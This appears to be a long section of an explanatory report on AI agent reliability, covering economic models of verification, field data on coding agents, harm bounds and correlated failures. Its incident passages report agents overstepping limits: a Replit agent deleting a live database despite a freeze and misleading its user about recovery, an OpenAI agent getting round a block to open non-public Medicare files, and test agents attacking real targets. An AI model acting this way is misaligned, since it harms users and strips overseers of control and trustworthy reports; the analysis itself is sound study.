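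An earlier version of Gans's paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), explores what happens when users can't see where the weak spots are. It treats tasks as points on a line, and the system knows the right answers at some of them. Between two known points it has to interpolate, and its expected error is largest in the middle of the gap. Gans compares this to a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 metres and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone who walks across spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average gap underfoot is

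0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If the pylons stand at random distances, the average gap the walker experiences is twice the engineer's average, because she spends more time crossing the longer gaps. If she tolerates an average gap of up to 6 metres, she would accept the bridge on the engineer's figure and reject it on her own. Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but she still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. This may help explain why better models still make surprising mistakes.

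If users can tell where a system is reliable, they can use it there and avoid it elsewhere, so even a system they would not use without that knowledge has some value. In practice, a well-calibrated confidence signal could provide it. Gans finds that while the model is too unreliable to use without such a signal, improving either one makes improving the other more valuable. Once the model is reliable enough to use without the signal, improving either one makes improving the other less valuable.

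The bridge example overstates the problem for most real benchmarks, because they sample tasks and don't average gaps. A benchmark that drew its tasks at random along the bridge would also give 6.8 metres. The later version avoids this weakness because it requires only that the benchmark's mix of tasks differ from the firm's.

### When the worker decides how much to check

So far the shop has chosen whether to check the AI's work, but often the worker decides. The ICML paper *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses what share of her tasks to give an AI system and how much effort to spend checking its output. She weighs her reward for success and penalty for failure against her effort. The firm cares more than she does about the result and less about her effort.

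For any given amount of checking, a worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates. She therefore does best by delegating either all of them or none, and a tiny change in her abilities can switch which is better. The table uses the paper's default settings, in which the AI is right 65% of the time and every worker is right 75% of the time without it. The slow worker needs twice as much effort as the fast ones to do a task by hand.

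| Worker | Share of AI errors she would catch at full effort | Her best choice | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 41.2% | Does everything by hand | 75.0% |
| Fast | 41.9% | Delegates everything and checks it | 74.3% |
| Fast | 85.7% | Delegates everything and checks it | 85.4% |
| Slow | 16.7% | Delegates everything and checks nothing | 65.0% |

The first two workers are nearly identical, yet one never uses the AI and the other always does. The AI makes the strong checker a much better worker. The slow worker met the firm's minimum standard before the AI arrived but now falls below it. Using the AI still makes sense for her, because it saves her a lot of effort and the firm bears most of the cost of the extra errors.

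A better AI can make this worse. Suppose a fast worker checks the AI's work as poorly as the slow one. If the AI is right 67% of the time, she works by hand and gets 75% of tasks right. If it improves to 69%, she delegates everything without checking, and her success rate falls to 69%. The firm could get the slow worker to work by hand again by doubling her reward and penalty. But Huang and colleagues warn that changing workers' incentives can make some of them less valuable to the firm, as improving the AI can.

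The sharp jumps depend on simplifications. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a worker would probably delegate some and keep others. Huang and colleagues report that the main pattern survives when difficulty varies and when workers misjudge the AI. Their ICML slides leave measuring the gains and losses in real workplaces to future work. The model therefore explains how workers with the same AI could get such different results, but it doesn't show how often they do.

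### Is human checking the bottleneck?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. In the refund formula, a would shrink towards zero and v would hardly change. The paper sorts work into four zones.

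| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They argue that the runaway risk zone grows because systems take on longer tasks faster than people get better at checking them. The argument also fits the early spread of AI in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

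Catalini and colleagues' most useful claim is that firms may profit from skipping checks even when checking would be better overall. Suppose the refund system is right 80% of the time and a missed error costs 500 cents, but the shop bears only 150 of them because the customer gives up and throws the headphones away. If checks catch 80% of errors, each request costs the shop 34 cents with checks and 32 without, so it doesn't check. Counting the customer's loss, each request costs 48 cents with checks and 102 without. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for such losses. In Murray, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from MIT's business school, Catalini predicts that the firms that profit will be those that can understand and insure these risks, a service he calls "liability as a service".

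The supply of people who can check work well may also shrink. People learn to check work by doing that work as juniors, and AI is taking over junior work. Experienced staff also supply training data for systems that may replace them. Murray cites a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't show that firms are running out of people who can check.

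Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in issue 447 of his newsletter *Import AI*, takes the conclusions of the paper by Catalini and colleagues seriously but asks whether it is "theory slop". He felt that parts of it read like AI-generated text, especially the economic theory, which seemed to him to be there for show, though he adds that there is no real way to know. In their acknowledgements, Catalini and colleagues thank four chatbots for their help and say that they did the verification themselves.

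A longer blog post, *Theory Slop*, also drafted with AI help, criticizes the paper for never citing Michael Kremer, the economist who published the O-ring theory in 1993, although the paper's argument depends on the idea that one failed check can ruin a whole output. The omission is a fault of scholarship and doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

The post's objection about licensing matters more. Doctors, lawyers and engineers sign off on their work and can lose their licences, so skipping checks is far from rational for them. In the refund formula, a licence raises the share of L that falls on whoever skips the check. The objection is convincing for prescriptions but doesn't apply to refunds, because refusing one doesn't require a licence.

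The post also finds a contradiction in the paper. If AI systems become as capable as Catalini and colleagues expect, they should be able to check each other's work, and human checking would no longer be the bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that AI checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check and create false confidence. Which side is right depends on how many errors the checker catches. Suppose an AI check costs 2 cents and the refund system is right 95% of the time. A request costs 27 cents without a check and 21 cents with the clerk's check. If the AI checker catches half of the errors, the cost falls to 19 cents, and the shop should prefer it to the clerk's check. If it catches only one error in ten because it makes the same mistakes as the refund system, the cost is 27 cents, the same as with no check.

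## What have short autonomous runs delivered in real work?

Agents working alone for minutes or hours have produced a lot of usable software. They have done much worse at open-ended research and whole freelance projects, and people still step in during most of the longer tasks that succeed. The evidence is mostly about programming. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public API are software engineering, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent.

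### How long people let agents run

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by its user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

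Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they turn this off. People who have used it fewer than 50 times approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped approving individual steps and instead watch for problems.

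That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. Users supplied missing context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many mistakes they let through. Users whom the product disappointed also probably left before reaching 750 sessions, which would make trust seem to grow with experience even if no one's opinion changed.

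Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so better models can't fully explain the increase. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

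The five-hour figure is for a 50% success rate, but at 80% the same model's horizon was 27 minutes. People who need dependable results have good reason to keep runs short, so some of the overhang may just be sensible caution. All of these figures are the company's own, and Claude itself judged how hard each employee's task was and whether it had succeeded.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's researchers give agents much longer tasks. By mid-August 2026, their agents were working about 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, for every workday of human labour, often with several running at once. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers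 they could replace. Six hours an agent spends on a failed experiment presumably add as much to the total as six hours on a successful one.

OpenAI estimates that its agents have reached a 35% success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But in the six months before its September report, more than half of the successes on tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention. If that share also applies to the 35%, the agents complete fewer than 18% of those tasks without help.

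Needing help doesn't make the agents useless. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, the agent succeeds 35% of the time, and she spends half an hour steering it and checking the result. If she notices every failure and redoes the work herself, she spends an average of

0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours

on the task instead of six. She comes out ahead as long as steering and checking take her less than 2.1 hours per attempt. Any errors she misses would reduce the saving.

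OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam reads the company's data as showing 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Both claims can be true because OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate, so an agent that completes a three-day task occasionally and with help could qualify.

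OpenAI's numbers also depend on an AI classifier's ratings of whether each task succeeded, and they exclude tasks whose outcome was rated uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, which is likely when an agent reports success, the published success rates are too high.

The most convincing sign of usefulness is a drop in requests for human technical help at OpenAI, a measure that doesn't depend on a classifier. OpenAI says its agents are very good at fixing faults in its research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions to one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions have moved to another channel run by people. High-level planning is still a very small part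 of what the agents do.

### Good engineering and rejected papers

An outside group has tested research agents working alone for much longer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took its research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access to produce its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

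Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. As in shadow mode, nothing depends on the agent's answer. Six days is far longer than the runs discussed so far, but most of the problems occurred in the first few hours.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The one technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers fixed. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators, who study these systems for a living, what would happen. Nine of the 11 who answered this question misjudged where the agents would be weak, expecting them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

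The original authors gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although each finished with more than half of its money unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the second paper's original authors, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

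The two agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer, an agent set up for this task, rejected every version. Its reviews contained many of the criticisms the authors later made, but mixed in with minor ones, and the two agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

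A researcher who had looked at the first agent's work after five hours might have sent it back to explore. That is a reason to try several short runs, with a person reading the results in between. The experiment didn't test this, since the humans stepped in only to fix the software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. They plan to test newer models. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims when the data went against them, which is better behaviour than METR saw from Sol on tasks scored by a program.

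Freelance work has the same difficulty, since the client's opinion decides whether a job is done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on complete projects of the kind clients pay remote freelancers to do. People compared each result with the professional's and judged whether it was good enough to accept. The best agent's automation rate, meaning the share of its projects that passed, was 2.5%. That was in October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to what the best agents would score now. Different measures can also give very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval study, published at about the same time, a model matched or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons, on tasks that came with the full context written out.

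### Twice as many code changes

The best field evidence on coding agents comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set a target for engineers to merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a bundle of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

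| | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in changed lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer had doubled by the tenth month, but not all of that came from AI, because the whole company was speeding up. He and colleagues compared each developer with her own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adopting the tools at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods miss gains that grow with use. They regard the company as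 an unusually favourable case because it paid for the tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment.

The gain doesn't seem to come from developers gaming the target. The median pull request didn't shrink, as it would have if they had split their work into smaller pieces. The extra changes also included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. But adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance.

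The share of changes that the company undid after merging did not rise. In the weeks after merging AI-written code, developers did not open bug fixes more often than new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that it's fairly weak, because a company undoes a change only if someone notices a problem, and some defects take months to show.

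Meanwhile, the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, and the share that no human reviewer looked at rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. Only the developer who had set the agent to work could have caught an error in those. If she didn't read the code either, the agent was working with almost full autonomy, whatever the company's policy was.

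Reviewers elsewhere are under similar pressure. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) blamed AI for larger and more numerous pull requests, often submitted with too little care. They said the load tires reviewers and leads to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI reviewers found it no easier to keep up.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person and an AI tool together received no review or comment from anyone else. Pull requests from an AI alone got much more attention, and project members closed only 1.3% of the rejected ones without comment. Reviewers seem to treat a person's name on a change as a sign that somebody has already checked it. Developers who had contributed little to a project even got their joint work with AI through faster, and with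 less scrutiny, than core members did.

### Why more code doesn't mean more finished software

Merged code still has to be turned into a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations at each stage of the work.

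| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

A developer with all three kinds of tool therefore writes about 17 times as much code and releases 30% more software. Her commits rise by 180%, the figure usually quoted in headlines.

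Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a weak-link model, a relative of the O-ring model. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with some work of its own, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to release. If the previous stage produces A times as much and people's effort at the next one stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

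Here θ is how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in the output of the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. If σ is 0, it can't replace any, and if σ is 1 or more, unlimited code would eventually produce unlimited software. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

If θ is 0.5, 1% more code gives about 0.5% more output at the next stage. Doubling the code raises that output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Each further stage shrinks the gain again. On this model, a firm gains more from a modest tool for reviewing or releasing software than from a much more powerful one for writing it. The calculation is a little pessimistic because it holds people's effort fixed at each stage, whereas developers can use the time they save writing code to review it.

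Counting releases may also understate what the tools achieve, since a release can contain more features than before. Pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied nearly doubled in size. Data from app stores weaken this objection, though. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the store for Google's Chrome browser. But total use of new apps during their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, and a larger share of the apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or users need more time to find them.

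The study has not been peer reviewed, and it relies partly on usage data from Microsoft, which sells one of the tools. It also leaves out software that firms build only for themselves, where an agent's work may go through fewer stages before it reaches users.

### Which work went well

The table compares the kinds of work by how people could tell whether the agent had succeeded.

| Work | How people can tell it worked | What happened |
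|---|---|---|
| Fixing research infrastructure | The experiment runs or it doesn't | Agents resolved nearly every fault, and OpenAI's staff ask each other for help less often |
| Code changes | Developers can run the code and undo a change | About 1.5 times as many per developer, with no rise in the share undone |
| Software releases | Users adopt the product or ignore it | 30% more releases, and no more use of new apps |
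| Research tasks of four to eight hours | Mostly a researcher's judgement | 35% succeed, and more than half of the successes had help |
| Open-ended research questions | Experts read the paper | Two rejections out of two |
| Whole freelance projects | A client would accept the result | 2.5% in October 2025 |

Agents did best where they got a quick and fairly trustworthy signal that something was wrong, such as a crashed server or a failed software test, because they could then try again without a person. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also got feedback from critical reviews, but a review doesn't show when a research question has been answered, and they stopped too early. Task length matters as well, but its effect can't be separated from that of feedback quality in this comparison, because the jobs with the vaguest goals were also among the longest.

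Anthropic accepts that software is unusually easy to supervise. People can test the output, compare versions and review changes before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so Anthropic expects trust in agents to grow more slowly there.

Customer service falls between the two. A refund request has a clear end point, and the payment system confirms that the money has moved, but nothing confirms that the decision was right. The number of closed cases is a poor measure of success, because a customer who gives up after a mistaken refusal is recorded the same way as one whose case the agent settled correctly.

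Refund decisions are also harder to take back than code. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. The company's example is sending an email to a customer, which a refund agent working alone does with every request.

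## Does keeping runs short keep the harm small?

People who want to use error-prone agents early have a simple safety argument. If an agent works for only a few minutes, can do only a few things and takes no step that a person can't undo, even its worst mistake will be affordable. The argument amounts to a limit on the harm from one run:

harm ≤ n × m

Here n is the number of actions the agent takes that affect the outside world, and m is the most harm any one of them can leave after people have undone what they can.

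Suppose the shop's agent handles forty refund requests in a run and can pay at most $100 on each. The shop can lose at most $4,000 in a run, or $1,000 if runs are cut to ten requests. But if the agent's login also lets it delete the order records, which would cost the shop $50,000, a shorter run barely helps, because the deletion takes seconds. To limit that loss, the shop has to remove the permission or keep a backup.

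The limit also depends on harms simply adding up, but they may not, because an agent that finds a password in one step can use it in the next. The shop therefore has to count everything the agent could reach, including things nobody meant to give it.

### Rare errors in large numbers

Suppose the agent handles one request per run and makes a harmful error in 0.1% of runs. In 99 of every 100 such errors it pays a wrong refund, which costs $5. In the other one it deletes the order records. The expected loss per request is

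0.001 × (0.99 × $5 + 0.01 × $50,000) ≈ $0.50

Deletions account for 99% of that loss but happen only once in 100,000 requests. At forty requests each working morning, or about 10,000 a year, the shop has a 90% chance of going its first year without a deletion. It would then record an average loss of half a cent per request, about a hundredth of the expected loss. Removing the permission to delete would cut the expected loss by 99% without making the agent more accurate.

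For this reason, the Princeton group (Rabanser and colleagues) reports safety separately from its overall reliability score. To get the safety score, the group multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1.

That score is also an average, so it has a milder form of the same problem. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks or a severe one in 1%. On Princeton's tracker, 11 of the 15 agents score 0.95 or more. The tests are also too small to reliably reveal rare disasters. With five attempts at each of the 191 tasks, an agent that causes a disaster in one run in a thousand has a 38% chance of causing none in all 955 runs.

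If 0.1% of runs contain a serious error, the shop, with its 10,000 requests a year, would see about ten serious errors a year. A supplier that sells the same agent to 100 such shops would be responsible for about 1,000, although each owner might reasonably think the problem was small.

### Why copies fail together

Errors do more damage when they happen at the same time. Suppose a manufacturer prints a confusing warranty date on a batch of headphones, and 100 shops sell them. If each shop has its own clerk and each clerk has a 10% chance of misreading the date, about ten shops will get it wrong, and there is practically no chance that half of them will. The clerks have different training and experience, and one who is unsure can ask a colleague.

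If all 100 shops use the same model with the same instructions, the date will probably mislead nearly every copy or nearly none. The expected number of shops that get it wrong is still ten, but there is now a 10% chance that all 100 do.

Real agents have repeated each other's mistakes. When Anthropic investigated how its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, it found that four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company, which shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. According to Fortune (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site in much the same way as another group later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

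Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues warn in their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that other agents can accept one agent's faulty output as a premise and build on it. The resulting failures are hard to detect or trace to their source.

Shared errors make a second opinion less useful. Two checkers that each miss one error in a thousand will together miss one in a million if their misses are independent, but one in 2,000 if the second misses half of what gets past the first. Using another supplier's model as the second checker may help only partly, because there is evidence that larger and more capable models make more similar errors. One advantage of shared errors is that once someone finds a mistake, the supplier can correct it in every copy.

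### Which limit failed?

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he later restored it by hand, Fortune (2025) reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to The Stack, Masad also said that Replit had backups that could restore a whole project with one click.

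A shorter run wouldn't have helped, because the weak point was permissions. Denying an agent access to a database prevents it from deleting the data, whereas it can disobey an instruction to leave the database alone. The damage turned out to be reversible, but Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and not tried to reverse it. Users therefore need to know how to undo an agent's work without relying on what it tells them.

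In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When it was blocked from some information, it found a way around the block and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

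The main weak point here was supervision. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the break-in seems to have taken about an hour, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, but the company didn't tell the Australian agency until 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

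A third case involved the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran security exercises 122 times and found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. One agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, which the maintainer rejected. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), all the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

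Permissions were the main weakness in the institute's tests. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off some of the developers' safeguards and given the agents internet access. Out-Law reports that it hadn't told them what they must not do online. Supervision was better than in the Medicare case but still slow. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it.

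Run length may have mattered more in Anthropic's own four incidents, which involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours of active work each. Its testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

| Incident | Run length | Permissions | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | Irrelevant, since a deletion takes seconds | Main weakness: the agent could change live data | The agent misled the user about recovering his data |
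| OpenAI's research agent | Probably irrelevant, at about an hour | Open web access without the usual safeguards | Main weakness: OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the breach |
| UK institute's test agents | Unclear, though the activity lasted up to three days | Main weakness: internet access with some safeguards off | Found within three days and contained in an hour |
| Anthropic's test agents | Probably contributed, at 10 to 34 hours | Main weakness: internet access that nobody intended | Anthropic found an incident from January only in August |

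How often agents do such things depends a lot on opportunity. At the UK institute, about one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six such runs, or one in 23,500. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests unrelated to security, it found seven, or one in 69 million.

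None of these figures is right for a refund agent. The institute's rate comes mostly from one model in tests that invited attacks, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do damage. But even a very low rate adds up when developers run agents billions of times. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

### Does unreliability protect people?

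Unreliable agents might seem safer than reliable ones in one respect, because they would probably fail to carry out a long harmful plan. Suppose a plan would take a person 40 hours, and an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours. If its failure rate is constant, it completes the plan about once in a million attempts. An agent would have to become reliable before it could do real damage this way, and its failed attempts would alert people to the danger.

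The protection is much weaker if the failure rate falls as a task goes on, as Hamilton found. With k = 0.6, the same agent completes the plan in 1.5% of attempts. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 18% of the time if the failure rate is constant and 30% if k is 0.6. These figures treat the plan as an ordinary task. In practice, people trying to stop it would lower the odds, but many copies could attempt it, which would raise the odds that at least one succeeds. The figures also don't apply to harms that need no plan, such as deleting a database.

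A related argument concerns the kind of mistakes that advanced systems will make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models fail by steadily doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error over many attempts at the same task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

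Suppose the correct refund is $60. An agent that always pays $40 has a squared error of 400, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that pays $40 half the time and $80 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, science questions, software repair tasks and questions about AI risk, usually collecting at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors, but on the hardest questions variance made up at least as large a share of their error as it did for smaller models.

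They conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging many attempts reduces the variance, but they note that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't be reset between attempts.

If errors are more scattered on long tasks, as the finding suggests, then errors on short tasks are more likely to be repeated, and all copies of a system share repeated errors. Short runs may therefore fail less often, but with a greater chance that many copies fail together. These errors are at least easier to find in a shadow-mode trial, because they recur.

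The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the paper's definition of incoherence uninteresting and objects that the paper switches between that definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. The paper measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, which doesn't show how much consistent error the model has. Suppose one agent has a total error of 0.5 and an incoherence of 0.9, and another has a total error of 0.02 and an incoherence of 0.5. The first is more incoherent, but its consistent error is 0.05, five times the second's 0.01.

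The link with reasoning length could also have another explanation. Some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible, in which case the scatter comes from the question and would appear in any model. The tasks also had clear right answers, so the experiments are weak evidence about a model that developers have trained towards the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that bias would dominate as such a model became more capable.

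Anthropic's incidents don't fit either description well. The models pursued one task for 10 to 34 hours, so they weren't really a hot mess, but their testers had given them that task. Anthropic blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish the task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that their targets were real. One internal model stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run.

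In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models said the environment was simulated before they acted, and this time they were right. Even so, the models took harmful actions often enough that their unreliability offered little protection.

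### Longer runs and fewer checks

Another danger is that success with short runs gives people a reason to lengthen them and check less. Suppose the shop's system gets 5% of its 10,000 yearly requests wrong, and the clerk checks every draft and catches 80% of the errors. Customers then receive 100 wrong decisions a year. The supplier improves the system so that it gets only 2% wrong, and the clerk, reassured, checks only one draft in ten, still catching 80% of the errors in those. Customers now receive 184 wrong decisions a year.

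A clean record on short runs is also weaker evidence about long runs than it seems. After 300 twenty-minute runs without a failure, the shop can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. In four-hour runs, a 1% failure rate per short run would become about 11% per long run if the rate is constant over time, or 4% if k is 0.6. The record is consistent with either figure. The shop would need to collect new evidence from four-hour runs, and it would have far fewer of them.

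Automatic approval has grown among experienced Claude Code users, and so has unreviewed code at the company that He and colleagues studied. Both trends are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it, because the models also improved, and some of the extra trust may be justified.

Longer tasks usually need more tools, so permissions tend to grow with run length. If the shop extends the agent's run and gives it access to the supplier's ordering system in the same week, n and m both rise. If something then goes wrong, the shop won't know which change to reverse.

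### What developers offer as proof

One protection against this drift is to require a safety case before giving an agent more freedom. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

Anthropic published something close to one in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that they would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy, and published it with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

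The break-ins came from later models and weren't catastrophes, so they don't contradict that conclusion. But they show how quickly such an assessment can go out of date. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests modelled on the incidents and given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

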